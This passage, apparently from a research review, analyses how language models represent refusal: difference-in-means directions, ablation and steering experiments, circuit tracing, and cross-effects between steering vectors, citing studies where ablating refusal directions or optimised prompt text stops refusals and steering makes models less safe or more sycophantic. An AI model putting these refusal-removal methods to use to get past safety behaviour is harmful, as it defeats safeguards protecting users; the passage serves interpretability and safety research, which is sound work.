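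However, the condition only rules out one direction working by changing the other. The two directions could still have a common source, since a single attention head could write λ + μ into the residual stream, and ablating λ would leave μ unchanged. They could also act on a common switch, as in the example with the threshold of 1.5, where the same component uses both directions even though ablating one does not affect the reading along the other. Ablating both lowers the total more than ablating one, so a common switch could also explain why the effects add up.

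At the layer and token where the researchers computed the difference in means, harmful and harmless prompts have the same average activation along any direction orthogonal to it. If the model uses such a direction to decide what to refuse, it must do so at other layers or tokens, or through differences between individual prompts that cancel in the average. Alternatively, refusal may need a constant input along the direction, whether or not the prompt is harmful. Ablating the direction would then stop refusals even though it carries no information about harm.

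Wollschläger and colleagues showed that text alone can change the reading along one of their independent directions. They added text to harmful prompts, optimised to lower the reading, and the model complied in 36 per cent of cases. But they also optimised the text for compliance, so the lower reading may not have been the cause.

They also acknowledge that every search used the same target responses, which may have limited how different the mechanisms could be. They generated the refusals and harmful answers among these targets by intervening with the difference-in-means direction. The searches therefore trained each new direction to reproduce that direction's effect on the output, which makes it more likely that all the directions act through the same later components.

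### Eleven kinds of refusal

Separate mechanisms should be easier to find among refusals made for different reasons. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven categories of refusal in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B. Six concern safety and content policy, including hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice. Two concern the model's limits, such as requests that treat it as a human. Another two contain incomplete requests and questions with no definite answer. The last comes from a test of whether models wrongly refuse harmless requests that sound harmful.

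For each category, Joad and colleagues computed a direction as the difference in means between 32 prompts that call for a refusal and 32 benign ones. In Gemma, the cosines between different categories' directions ranged from about −0.06 to 0.92 and were typically 0.4 to 0.6. Noise cannot explain the differences between categories, because directions from separate samples of the same category had cosines of about 0.97 or more.

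However, ten of the eleven categories used the same pool of benign prompts, and a shared baseline alone can give unrelated directions a cosine of about 0.5, so the typical values are weak evidence that the categories have anything in common. The nearly orthogonal pairs are better evidence of a difference, because a shared baseline would normally have raised their cosines. The directions also formed two groups, one for the safety-related categories and one for the four about limits and missing information. One safety category came from the same data set as those four but fell into the safety group, so the source of the prompts does not explain the grouping.

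Joad and colleagues then steered each model with each direction on 100 harmful and 100 benign prompts, chosen so that the unsteered model refused half of each set. At the steering strength they report for Gemma, all eleven directions made the model refuse 92 to 100 per cent of the harmful prompts and 93 to 100 per cent of the benign ones. They describe this as a single control knob, meaning that using any of the directions to increase refusal of harmful requests also increases refusal of harmless ones.

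Any two effective directions will look alike when refusal rates are near 100 per cent, so their results at lower steering strengths in Gemma are more informative. The figures below are the percentages of benign prompts that the model refused.

| Directions | Strength 30 | Strength 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Four for limits and missing information | 38–40 | 47–71 |
| Seven related to safety | 56–82 | 96–100 |

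The four directions about limits and missing information had weaker effects, doing about as much at strength 60 as the other seven did at strength 30. A single mechanism shared by all eleven would produce this difference if these four had about half as large a component along the direction it responds to. The difference does not prove that such a mechanism exists.

The other models had larger exceptions. Steering Llama with the direction for incomplete requests raised its refusal rate only to 65 per cent on harmful prompts and 70 per cent on benign ones. In Qwen, the same category's direction had practically no effect, with refusal rates of 50 and 47 per cent. Qwen's other ten directions all produced rates of at least 90 per cent.

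The directions also changed how the models refused. One model was asked how to steal money from an old lady. When steered with the direction for incomplete requests, it replied that it could not understand the question. When steered with the direction for requests that treat the model as human, it replied that it was not a person.

Joad and colleagues used a language model to classify the reasons given in the refusals that each direction produced. In Gemma, the directions for unsupported and humanising requests produced only refusals that cited the model's limits, while the safety directions mostly produced refusals that cited safety. The pattern was weaker in the other models. In both Llama and Qwen, the direction for humanising requests most often produced refusals that cited safety. A direction therefore influences the reason a model gives, but the reason also depends on the model and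 the prompt.

Ablation gave less uniform results than steering. Joad and colleagues report that ablating the general safety direction removed most safety refusals but left refusal rates of roughly 30 to 50 per cent in the four categories about limits and missing information. In another test, they pooled refused prompts from all eleven categories. Ablating a single category's direction stopped at most 14 per cent of these refusals in Gemma, at most 39 per cent in Llama, and between 1 and 74 per cent in Qwen. Ablating a direction computed from a mixture of all categories stopped 70 to 87 per cent, depending on the model. They infer that the categories share a substantial component, which a direction from one category captures poorly.

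The two ablation tests are hard to reconcile. About 65 per cent of the pooled prompts came from the safety-related categories, so ablating a direction that removes most safety refusals should have stopped a large share of the refusals in the pool. In Gemma, ablating the general safety direction stopped only 1.8 per cent of them. Different test prompts seem unlikely to explain so large a gap, so the mixed direction's success is better evidence for a common component than the other directions' failures are for separate components.

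### The common core of refusal latents

Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders with 16,384 latents per layer to find what the directions share. For each category, they compared how often each latent was active on refused harmful prompts and on answered benign ones, and kept the 1,000 latents with the largest difference. At each of three layers of Gemma, between 878 and 893 latents appeared in all eleven lists. The remaining latents appeared in only one or a few lists and often matched a style or subject, such as short replies expressing confusion or legal disclaimers. They call the shared latents a reusable core and the rest a specialised tail.

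They also built a steering direction for each category from the decoder directions of its ten highest-ranked latents. In Gemma, these directions again raised refusals of harmful and benign prompts together, while random latents had much weaker and less regular effects. Steering was less effective for unsupported requests, where the model refused 71 per cent of harmful prompts and 65 per cent of benign ones at the highest strength.

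This test supports the idea that the top latents affect refusal, but the core of nearly 900 may be partly an artefact. Nearly all the categories had the same benign prompts, so a latent that is rarely active on those prompts tends to rank higher in every list. Fewer than 1,000 latents may also be more active on the refused prompts, since only a small fraction is active on any one token. Latents inactive on both sets of prompts have a difference of zero, and if these ties filled the lower places in the lists, the same latents could appear there every time. Comparing the ten latents used for steering would avoid most of this problem.

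A latent in the core may also represent different things in different categories. An automated labelling procedure described one common latent as responding to requests for harmful public messages when given the combined data, but to unsupported kinds of input when given only the prompts about the model's limits.

### Does the reason for a refusal come after the decision?

Son and colleagues propose that models first commit to refusing and only later specify why. In this account, "don't know" refusals and safety refusals share an early stage, and late layers add the reason. If so, the reasons given in Joad and colleagues' steered refusals could come from processing after the model commits to refusing, rather than from different ways of reaching that commitment.

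To separate what knowledge refusals and safety refusals share from what is specific to each, Son and colleagues defined a common direction halfway between the two, (k + s)/‖k + s‖, where k and s are the unit directions for knowledge and safety refusals. Both k and s had a component of 0.92 to 0.95 along the common direction, and the researchers treated the remainder of each as specific to that kind of refusal.

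These figures follow entirely from the cosine c between k and s, so they add no new information. The common component is √((1 + c)/2), which gives 0.92 to 0.95 for cosines of 0.70 to 0.79. The remainder is (k − s)/2 for knowledge refusals and (s − k)/2 for safety refusals, so the two "specific" parts lie along the same axis with opposite signs. The calculation would give this result even if one kind of refusal used many special features and the other used none.

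Son and colleagues then measured the two differences in means along the final layer's version of this axis throughout the model. Both stayed near zero until the last layers, where the difference for knowledge refusals became positive and the one for safety refusals became negative. The opposite signs at the final layer follow from how the axis is defined. The late separation is better evidence because it also appeared with axes from other layers. But the researchers did not rescale the differences to a common length, and vectors that grow through the model tend to differ most near the end.

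Probes provide independent evidence that the relation between the two kinds of refusal is asymmetric. A probe trained to tell safety refusals from matched answerable prompts was 80 to 86 per cent accurate when tested on knowledge refusals and their own matched prompts. A probe trained on knowledge refusals was only 58 to 63 per cent accurate on safety refusals, where guessing would give 50 per cent. The cosine between two directions is the same whichever one is taken first, so it could not have revealed this asymmetry.

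Son and colleagues take the asymmetry to mean that safety refusals rely more on the common component. A simpler possibility is that the knowledge probe has the wrong offset for safety prompts. If all safety prompts score high along the probe's weight vector, the probe may classify nearly all of them as refusals, even if the refused ones score higher than the answerable ones. Measuring how often the probe ranks a refused prompt above its answerable counterpart would remove the effect of the offset.

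### Tracing steering vectors to the output

Cheng and colleagues studied how a refusal vector affects a model's output. In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B, they compared three refusal vectors for the same layer, one computed as a difference in means and two that they trained. In Qwen3-8B, they tested only the difference in means.

Their method, a form of activation patching, treats the model as a graph. Its nodes include the attention parts and MLPs, and an edge leads from one component's output to a later component's input. The researchers run the model with and without steering on the same text, which includes the response so far. At each position where the two runs favour different next tokens, they compute

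m = score of the steered run's token − score of the unsteered run's token

Patching an edge means replacing the value it carries in the unsteered run with the value from the steered run. If this raises m, the edge helps carry the steering effect.

Testing every edge this way would be slow, so Cheng and colleagues estimate the change as

(a′ − a)·g

where a and a′ are the output of the edge's first component without and with steering. The vector g is the gradient of m with respect to the input of the edge's second component, averaged over ten steering strengths from weak to full. They average these estimates over the positions in many responses and use a greedy algorithm to assemble the most important edges into a circuit C.

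To test the circuit, they steer the model but hold every edge outside C at its unsteered value. The faithfulness of the circuit is

F(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where m(M) is the value for the fully steered model and m(∅) the value without steering. For example, if steering raises m from −2 to 4 and the circuit alone raises it to 3.1, its faithfulness is 5.1/6, or 0.85. Cheng and colleagues used 0.85 as the threshold for a faithful circuit. For the difference in means, about 900 of 8,790 edges were enough in Gemma, or 10 per cent. The shares were 11 per cent in Llama and 8 per cent in Qwen. The edges outside the circuit had a faithfulness near 0.

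They then measured the overlap between the circuits for the three vectors, dividing the number of shared edges by the size of the smaller circuit. The overlap between a smaller circuit for one vector and a larger one for another was consistently about 90 per cent or more. Two random circuits, each with 10 per cent of the edges, would overlap by only 10 per cent on average.

Circuits can overlap without doing the same job, so the researchers also swapped them. They steered with one vector while letting its effect pass only through the circuit found for another. Every combination preserved most of the effect, whereas random circuits of twice the size had a faithfulness below 10 per cent. The vectors' cosine similarities were only 0.10 to 0.42, so the swap is strong evidence that quite different directions can act through the same later components.

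The low cosines may partly reflect differences in coordinates that have little effect. Cheng and colleagues set 85 to 96 per cent of a vector's coordinates to zero, choosing those with the least estimated influence on the output, and kept most of the vector's effect. The remaining coordinates were the same across vectors more often than chance would predict. This fits the earlier division of a vector into parts that do and do not affect the output.

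A random circuit is a weak control because random edges may not form a connected path to the output. A better control would be a circuit for steering something unrelated, such as formality, at the same layer. If the refusal vectors also worked through that circuit, the researchers would have found a general path for steering rather than a mechanism for refusal.

The vectors are also less independent than their cosines suggest. The researchers built all of them to control the same behaviour, and they steered with the difference-in-means vector to generate some of the training responses for the other two. Finding similar circuits is therefore less surprising than it would be for vectors from different kinds of refusal.

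Finally, the circuits describe steered refusals, which may differ from ordinary ones. Holding all attention weights at their unsteered values reduced the steering effect by only 8.8 per cent on average, while doing the same to the value vectors reduced it by 64 per cent. This difference may arise because the steering vector was added at every token. A head's attention weights sum to 1, so the steering vector makes nearly the same direct contribution to the head's output whichever tokens the head attends to. In an ordinary refusal, heads have to move information about the harmful words to the position where the reply begins, so attention weights probably matter more.

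### One switch or one route?

Wollschläger and colleagues' independent mechanisms and Cheng and colleagues' interchangeable circuits could both be real, because the two studies examined different things. Cheng and colleagues followed a vector's effect from the steering layer onwards, which doesn't show how a prompt activates that direction. Joad and colleagues also injected a direction partway through the model in their steering experiments. Cheng's and Joad's results therefore support a common switch, or at least a common set of later components, but leave open how many ways a prompt can activate it.

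The evidence for several routes is weaker. Neither of the independent directions depends on the other, but they could be two parts of one signal. Zhao and colleagues separate harmfulness from refusal. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in many languages, summarises their work as showing that a model can still represent an input as harmful after a jailbreak has suppressed the refusal. This does not establish a second route either, because representing harm and refusing could be successive steps on one route.

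A shared switch is also uncertain, especially for refusals unrelated to safety. Cheng and colleagues did not test such refusals, and the directions for them were the least effective in Joad and colleagues' experiments. One could test for a shared switch by repeating the circuit exchange with Wollschläger and colleagues' independent directions and the directions for Joad and colleagues' eleven categories, all at the same layer. If the circuit for safety refusals carried the effects of all these directions but not those of a formality vector, the directions would very probably share a switch.

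Finding out whether the routes are the same requires an experiment without steering. Son and colleagues' matched prompts would suit it, because each refused prompt has an answerable counterpart. A researcher would first identify components that pass information towards the switch in safety refusals. While the model processes a refused prompt, the researcher would then hold either these components or the switch at the values from the answerable counterpart. The possible explanations predict different results for safety refusals and "don't know" refusals:

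| Explanation | Hold the safety route fixed | Hold the safety switch fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Same route and same switch | Both kinds stop | Both kinds stop |
| Different routes, same switch | Only safety refusals stop | Both kinds stop |
| Different routes and switches | Only safety refusals stop | Only safety refusals stop |

The researcher should repeat the test with the components for "don't know" refusals, since one kind of refusal could depend on the other's route but not the reverse. It would also help to measure both the signal at the switch and the reply. If the model still refuses after the signal from the safety route has disappeared, another component may have taken over, or the researcher may have found only one of several circuits that can produce the same refusal.

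## Does similarity between directions predict steering side effects?

Because of what later layers do, steering along orthogonal directions can have the same effect, and steering along similar directions can have opposite effects. Finding out how often this matters requires steering many behaviours, measuring the effects on many others and comparing the results with the angles between the directions. Ong and colleagues did this for 67 behaviours in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. The behaviours range from using analogies and commenting code to showing empathy and refusing borderline requests.

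### The cross-effect matrix

For each behaviour, Ong and colleagues computed a difference in means from about 50 pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair expressing the behaviour and the other suppressing it. They scaled the resulting unit vector and added it at every token, at one layer per model. A strength of 0.05 means the added vector is 5 per cent as long as a typical activation.

A behaviour can only change on prompts where it might appear, and a request to fix a bug gives a model little reason to show empathy. The test therefore used 96 prompts, 16 from each of six situations, including ambiguous requests ("Book me a flight"), coding problems, upset customers and borderline-harmful questions. For each steered behaviour, the team found the widest range of strengths that still gave coherent text and chose five strengths within it. They then sampled four replies to every prompt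 at each strength, which gave 1,920 replies per behaviour and about 128,000 per model. Another language model, Gemma-4-31B, scored every reply on all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4.

For each prompt, they fitted a straight line to the scores s of the target behaviour at the different strengths α. Its slope is

β = Σ(α − ᾱ)s / Σ(α − ᾱ)²

where ᾱ is the average strength and the sums run over the 20 replies. The average of the 96 slopes is M_ij, the effect of steering behaviour i on behaviour j, and these averages make up the cross-effect matrix. Multiplying M_ij by the width of the range of strengths gives the total change in score. If the range runs from −0.02 to 0.02 and the slope is 7.5, the score changes by 0.3 points.

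A direction that does not change the behaviour it is meant to steer provides little evidence about side effects. Nguyen and colleagues, for example, found cosines of 0.30 to 0.64 between directions in Qwen-3.5-9B that had no effect on behaviour. Ong and colleagues therefore used a behaviour as a source only if steering it significantly moved its own score the right way in at least one situation and never significantly the wrong way. This left 52 sources in each Gemma model and 47 in Qwen. The other behaviours remained as targets.

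They tested whether each effect differs from zero by dividing M_ij by its standard error, σ/√96, where σ is the standard deviation of the slopes across prompts. With over 3,000 effects per model, many would pass an ordinary 5 per cent threshold by chance. They therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which aims to keep false positives to 5 per cent of the effects declared significant. In Gemma-3-4B, 1,124 effects passed, so about 56 of them could be false positives.

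Steering with random directions changed the scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength. The median significant side effect was about 30 times as large. This check covered only six cases with one random seed, but it suggests that the side effects depend on the direction and do not come from disturbing the model in general.

### Side effects are common and often asymmetric

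Between 33 and 50 per cent of the tested pairs showed a significant side effect, depending on the model. A typical source affected 22 to 33 other behaviours. When Ong and colleagues rebuilt the matrix from separate halves of the prompts, the two versions had rank correlations of 0.73 to 0.86, so the overall pattern is fairly reproducible.

Much of it comes from one trade-off between elaborate and terse replies, which accounts for about 64 per cent of the variance in each matrix. For instance, steering that increases initiative also tends to increase examples and step-by-step teaching and to reduce minimal answers. After rescaling each target to the same variance, the matrices had an effective dimension of 4.6 to 4.9, compared with 23 to 26 for shuffled versions. The judge does not simply score these behaviours as if they were the same, because the main pattern in its scores for unsteered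 replies explained only 9 to 10 per cent of their variance. Many side effects may therefore reflect one broad change in the replies, which need not involve a shared mechanism for each pair of behaviours.

Steering one behaviour can also increase another even when steering the second decreases the first. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18 to 26 per cent had opposite signs like this. There were 39 such pairs in Gemma-3-4B, including thoroughness and disclosing uncertainty, 95 in Gemma-3-12B and 53 in Qwen. A stricter test, which required both effects in a pair to hold up with their observed signs, confirmed all 39 in Gemma-3-4B, 89 of the 90 with enough data in Gemma-3-12B and 46 of the 53 in Qwen.

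Cosine similarity cannot reproduce this, because cos(u, v) = cos(v, u). A small example shows how the asymmetry can arise. Suppose that the steering vectors for behaviours A and B are v_A = (1, 0) and v_B = (0, 1), and that later layers transform whatever one adds by

W = [[1, −0.5], [0.8, 1]]

Suppose the model expresses behaviour A according to the reading along r_A = (1, 0) at the later layer, and behaviour B according to the reading along r_B = (0, 1). Steering A produces Wv_A = (1, 0.8) at that layer, which raises B by 0.8. Steering B produces Wv_B = (−0.5, 1), which lowers A by 0.5. These side effects occur even though the cosine between v_A and v_B is 0.

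The cosine between the transformed vectors, (1, 0.8) and (−0.5, 1), is 0.21 whichever behaviour one steers, so it cannot distinguish the two effects either. Steering A changes B by r_B·Wv_A, and steering B changes A by r_A·Wv_B. When each behaviour's r and v are the same, as here, these effects are equal for every pair of behaviours only if W is symmetric, and nothing in a transformer makes it symmetric. An attention head can read information about A and write something that affects B without any component doing the reverse.

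A symmetric measure cannot fully predict asymmetric effects. In the example, the best symmetric prediction is the average of the two effects, 0.15, which misses each by 0.65. More generally, a square matrix of effects, M, is the sum of a symmetric part, (M + Mᵀ)/2, and an antisymmetric part, (M − Mᵀ)/2, which no symmetric measure can capture. In Ong and colleagues' data, the antisymmetric part held 35 to 41 per cent of the matrix's squared size. A symmetric measure could therefore account for at most 59 to 65 per cent, and somewhat less if we exclude each behaviour's effect on itself.

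Asymmetry limits the prediction of signs even less. When the two effects in a pair have opposite signs, a symmetric measure gets exactly one of them right. Among pairs coupled both ways, 18 to 26 per cent have opposite signs, so a symmetric measure could predict at most about 87 to 91 per cent of the signs correctly. If cosine similarity does much worse than these limits, asymmetry can't be the only reason.

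### How much cosine similarity explains

It does much worse. Ong and colleagues held out one behaviour at a time and fitted a line relating cosine to side effect on the remaining pairs. They then used the line to predict side effects involving the held-out behaviour, both when it was steered and when it was measured. The table gives the percentage of variance in side effects that the predictions explained.

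| Measure | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cosine | 6 | 1 | 19 |
| Cosine after whitening | 20–21 | 21–23 | 16–17 |
| Ordinary cosine without the directions' main common component | 6 | 23 | 3 |

The ordinary cosine explained at most 19 per cent, and the best variant in any model explained 23 per cent. These values are small but not due to chance, since none of 2,000 random shuffles of the data matched the ordinary cosine's result in any model.

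The last row shows why there is no simple way to improve the measure. Removing the component that the steering directions have in common raised the explained variance from 1 to 23 per cent in Gemma-3-12B, but lowered it from 19 to 3 per cent in Qwen. The shared component obscures the useful information in Gemma but contains most of it in Qwen, so a researcher would need to measure side effects first to know which variant to use. Even the 23 per cent is slightly inflated, because Ong and colleagues picked the best variants after seeing the results.

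The layer matters too. In a smaller experiment on Gemma-3-4B with 26 sources, they steered each behaviour at its own layer instead of a common one, and the ordinary cosine explained none of the variation in side effects. They ruled out comparing vectors from different layers as the reason, because directions from a single layer did no better. This experiment also used fewer prompts and the same steering strength for every source, so the change of layer may not fully explain the result.

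Another reason for the poor predictions is that some targets respond to almost any steering, and the cosine between two vectors does not measure how easily the target behaviour changes. The target's identity alone explained 34 to 49 per cent of the variance in the size of side effects, while the source's identity explained only 5 to 15 per cent.

### Forecasting from unsteered text

Ong and colleagues' alternative treats the source and the target differently, as in the example with W. They recorded activations for 1,288 to 2,039 ordinary replies per model, at the steering layer and at another layer four or five layers later. From these they estimated a matrix W that predicts the later activation from the earlier one. They also trained a linear probe r_j on the later activations to predict the judge's score for each behaviour j. The forecast is

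M̂_ij = ⟨Wv_i, r_j⟩

which is the reading of behaviour j after W has carried the steering vector v_i forward. Ong and colleagues call W the propagation map. It resembles the Jacobian, but they estimated it from correlations in ordinary text. If two features usually occur together, W can link them even if changing one has no effect on the other. A successful forecast is therefore not evidence of a causal path inside the model.

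They tested the forecast by comparing its ranking of each source's side effects with the measured ranking. The tests included only the 37 to 46 targets that the probes could detect reliably. The table shows the average rank correlations for held-out sources.

| Method | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cosine | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Whitened cosine | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
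| Probe without W, ⟨v_i, r_j⟩ | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Propagation forecast, ⟨Wv_i, r_j⟩ | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Measurement reliability | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

The last row gives an estimate of the highest correlation a perfect forecast could reach, given the noise in the measured side effects. The forecast did better than the ordinary cosine in all three models but remained far below this ceiling, with correlations of only 0.22 to 0.30 across all 67 targets. In the Gemma models, replacing the target's steering vector with a probe gave much of the improvement even without the map W.

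It is unclear whether the forecast predicts the sign of a side effect better than cosine does. Among the tenth of side effects that it predicted to be largest, the forecast gave the correct sign in 68 to 78 per cent of cases, while always guessing the more common sign was right in 50 to 58 per cent. Cosine, applied in the same way, was right in 66 to 75 per cent. When Ong and colleagues compared the two methods on cases where both could make a prediction, the forecast's advantage was 1 to 4 percentage points, and the confidence interval included zero in every model. The forecast does cover more behaviours, because it needs only a probe for the target behaviour and so works even when no known vector can steer that behaviour.

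The forecast is also poor at finding the largest side effects. A better method ignores the source and ranks targets by how much they changed when the team steered other behaviours. Of the five side effects this method ranked highest, 42 to 54 per cent were among the largest tenth, compared with 25 to 34 per cent for the forecast. But this method requires steering experiments, which the forecast is meant to avoid.

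Most of the error seems to come from the probes. When Ong and colleagues replaced Wv_i with the activation change that steering caused, the correlations were still only 0.33 to 0.45. Fitting new readouts to the measured side effects raised the correlations to between 0.65 and 0.70 for sources held out of the fitting. The later activations therefore contain a good deal of information about side effects, which probes trained on ordinary text miss.

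These results all depend on the judge model's scores. A judge from another model family gave similar rankings, but agreement with a human rater was weaker. The rater, one of the authors, scored replies for 15 behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, and the rank correlation between the two sets of scores reached the team's target of 0.70 for only four behaviours. The matrix is therefore better evidence of how steering changes a language model's assessment of the replies than of what a person would notice.

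### Does overlap with a refusal direction explain safety effects?

Predicting side effects matters most when steering for a harmless purpose makes a model less safe. A developer could check for this by computing the cosine between the steering vector and a refusal direction, but researchers disagree on whether this works. Ong and colleagues link this debate to Korznikov and colleagues' *The Rogue Scalpel* (2025), one of several papers that report weaker safety behaviour after steering.

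The best evidence that similarity predicts side effects comes from Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*. They steered six models with nine vectors for behaviours such as sycophancy and openness, then measured how often the models gave unsafe replies to harmful requests. Vectors that pointed against the refusal direction tended to make models less safe, and vectors that pointed along it made them safer. They tested each model with three prompt formats. In 17 of the 18 combinations of model and format, the correlation between a vector's cosine similarity to the refusal direction and the change in unsafe replies was between −0.78 and −0.99. In the other, the smallest model with one of the formats, it was 0.15.

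To test whether the component along the refusal direction causes the change in safety, researchers removed it from each steering vector before applying the vector. This reduced the average absolute change in the rate of unsafe replies by only 11 to 25 per cent, depending on the model, so most of the effect seems to come from other parts of the vectors.

Li and colleagues suggest that refusal depends on more than one direction, or that later layers recreate the missing component. Either would explain how an overlap could predict an effect without causing most of it. With only nine vectors, though, the correlation could also easily arise in other ways. The cosines fell into two groups, one positive and one negative, so any property that separated the same two groups of behaviours would have predicted safety almost as well.

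Ong and colleagues found no relationship between a source's cosine with the refusal direction and its measured effect on how strictly the model refused. The correlations in the three models were −0.22, −0.13 and −0.11, with 95 per cent confidence intervals that all included zero and reached at most 0.19. To be useful as a safety check, the cosine would need a clearly positive correlation with the effect. The intervals exclude that, but they are too wide to establish that there is no relationship.

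Both teams tested Qwen2.5-7B, so a difference between models cannot be the whole explanation. Their experiments on it differed in many other ways.

| | Li and colleagues | Ong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vectors | 9 | 46, not counting refusal |
| Steering layer | 19 of 28 | 13 of 28 |
| Refusal direction | Harmful minus harmless requests | Prompts that express minus prompts that suppress strict refusal |
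| Test prompts | Harmful requests | 96 prompts, of which 16 were borderline |
| Outcome | Share of unsafe replies | Judge's score for strict refusal |
| Correlation of cosine with safer or stricter replies | 0.92 to 0.96 | −0.11 |

Chance is unlikely to explain the difference between the two results. With nine independent vectors, a correlation of 0.96 has a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.82 to 0.99, whereas the upper limit of Ong and colleagues' interval for this model is 0.19.

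The two studies' steering strengths are hard to compare. Li and colleagues added up to 1.5 times the original difference in means, so longer vectors were added at greater strength. Ong and colleagues scaled every vector to length 1 and chose the range of strengths separately for each source. Their correlation in Qwen was near zero both for the effect per unit of strength (−0.02) and for the effect over the whole range (−0.11), so their choice of ranges does not seem to have hidden a strong relationship. But a relationship could still appear at strengths they didn't test.

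The test prompts seem a more likely cause. Ong and colleagues' measure averages over six situations, five of which give the model little reason to refuse, so a vector that strongly weakens refusals of harmful requests might barely change the average. The choice of vectors may also matter. If the vectors for most of their 46 behaviours, such as using analogies, have cosines near zero with the refusal direction, the cosines vary too little to predict much.

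The difference between the refusal directions could also contribute. Li and colleagues contrast harmful with harmless requests, so their direction may capture harmfulness as well as refusal. Neither team tested which difference matters. One could settle much of this by steering Qwen2.5-7B with both sets of vectors on the same harmful requests, at both layers, and comparing the results with both refusal directions.

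Until someone does this, a low cosine with a refusal direction is weak evidence that a vector is safe. Li and colleagues' own results support this, because their vectors still changed model safety after the cosine became exactly 0.

### Does making vectors orthogonal remove interference?

Making two steering vectors orthogonal, by removing from one its component along the other, may not prevent side effects. It would work if overlap between the vectors caused the side effects, but in the example with W, the vectors are already orthogonal and steering A still raises B by 0.8.

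Increasing A without affecting B requires a vector v for which r_B·Wv = 0. In the example, v = (1, −0.8) works because it changes A by 1.4 and B by 0. This vector is not orthogonal to v_B (their cosine is −0.62), because it has to cancel the change in B that later layers would otherwise add.

In *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026) tested orthogonalisation on the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). They compared unmodified vectors with partly and fully orthogonal ones in a Llama and a Mistral model. According to Ong and colleagues' summary, making the vectors orthogonal did not eliminate interference between the traits.

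*Activation-Space Personality Steering* (Bhandari, Fay and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study, did not address whether similarity between directions predicts side effects. Its main results cover only each vector's effect on its own trait. The study found that three principal components contained 93 to 96 per cent of the variance of the five trait directions, and it projected the directions onto a few such components before steering. The components are orthogonal to one another, but the projected trait vectors generally are not. In three dimensions, five vectors cannot all be orthogonal to one another, and their typical cosine must be at least 0.41 in absolute value.

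That three components contain 93 to 96 per cent of the variance is also less striking than it seems. Five directions differ from their average along at most four dimensions, so three components would contain 75 per cent of the variance even if it were spread evenly across all four.

Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time*, also report that simply combining personality vectors fails because they interfere. To avoid this, they add the vectors one at a time and train the probe for each new trait on activations that the earlier vectors have already changed. This accounts for how the model responds to the earlier ones, which orthogonalising a fixed set of vectors does not.

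Other results give more support to the idea that steering along orthogonal directions has few side effects. In *PERSONA*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) extracted vectors for both ends of each Big Five trait and described them as approximately orthogonal, although some pairs, such as nervous and careless, had a positive cosine. In Qwen2.5-7B, they applied the outgoing vector at a fixed strength and varied the strength of the compassion vector. Each unit increase in the compassion vector's strength raised agreeableness by an average of 5.3 points out of 100 and extraversion by 0.6 points.

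Feng and colleagues conclude that the two traits are causally independent. The side effect was only about 11 per cent as large as the intended effect, but it was probably not zero (95 per cent confidence interval 0.4 to 0.8). Agreeableness also started at 91 points, which left little room for the intended effect. And because they never varied the strength of the outgoing vector, they could not test whether it affects agreeableness. That is a separate question, because Ong and colleagues' data show an asymmetry.

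Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, combined steering vectors for reply language, reply length and compliance with harmful requests in four models. Vectors closer to orthogonal were easier to combine. But with only three attributes, the effect of the angle is hard to separate from the effects of other differences between the attributes. The vectors for language and conciseness became more similar at later layers, where language steering worked badly even on its own. The layer could therefore explain both the higher cosine similarity and the worse result.

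## What besides a shared mechanism can cause side effects?

Steering a model to stop refusing harmful requests can also make it more sycophantic. One explanation is that refusing requests and avoiding sycophancy depend on some of the same components. But the side effect could also come from the steering vector, from damage to the model, from the text the model writes or from how researchers score it. These explanations predict different patterns, so experiments can often tell them apart.

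### The SteeringSafety benchmark

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, report this side effect in Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They steered each model towards five separate goals: complying with harmful requests, contradicting a supplied text less often, inventing fewer facts, showing less explicit bias, and showing less implicit bias. They then measured changes in other behaviours, using 18 data sets in all, which cover social behaviours (such as sycophancy and trying to prolong the conversation), reasoning, epistemic integrity, moral judgement and political views.

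The team compared five steering methods. DIM and ACE both start from a difference in means. DIM ablates this direction throughout the model, while ACE resets the component along it, at one layer, to its average on the contrasting prompts. The other three methods add a vector. CAA uses a difference in means from multiple-choice prompts, PCA uses the main axis along which the activations vary, and LAT uses the main axis of differences between randomly paired activations. For each method, the team searched for the layer and strength that best achieved the goal, discarding settings that changed next-token probabilities too much on ordinary instructions.

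They measure side effects by their entanglement,

E = √[(1/n) Σ (y′_d − y_d)²]

where y_d and y′_d are the scores on data set d without and with steering, and the sum runs over the n data sets outside the goal. A 20-point fall on one of four data sets gives an entanglement of 10 points, and so does a 10-point rise on all four. Because squaring removes the sign, they also report how much of E² comes from harmful changes. The table gives E in percentage points, with the harmful share in brackets. It leaves out political views.

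| Measured behaviour | Refusal suppressed | Hallucination reduced | Bias reduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social behaviours | 12.9 (99%) | 4.2 (62%) | 3.7 (67%) |
| Moral judgement | 9.7 (92%) | 6.9 (90%) | 3.4 (93%) |
| Epistemic integrity | 6.6 (30%) | 3.1 (61%) | 3.1 (76%) |
| Reasoning | 0.9 (93%) | 1.1 (91%) | 0.8 (85%) |

Across models, suppressing refusal consistently worsened social behaviours, especially sycophancy and prolonging the conversation, and no kind of steering changed reasoning much. Other side effects varied by model. Suppressing refusal severely worsened explicit bias and moral judgement in Llama but had negligible effects on them in Qwen. Steering models away from contradicting a supplied text moved political views to the left in Gemma and to the right in Llama.

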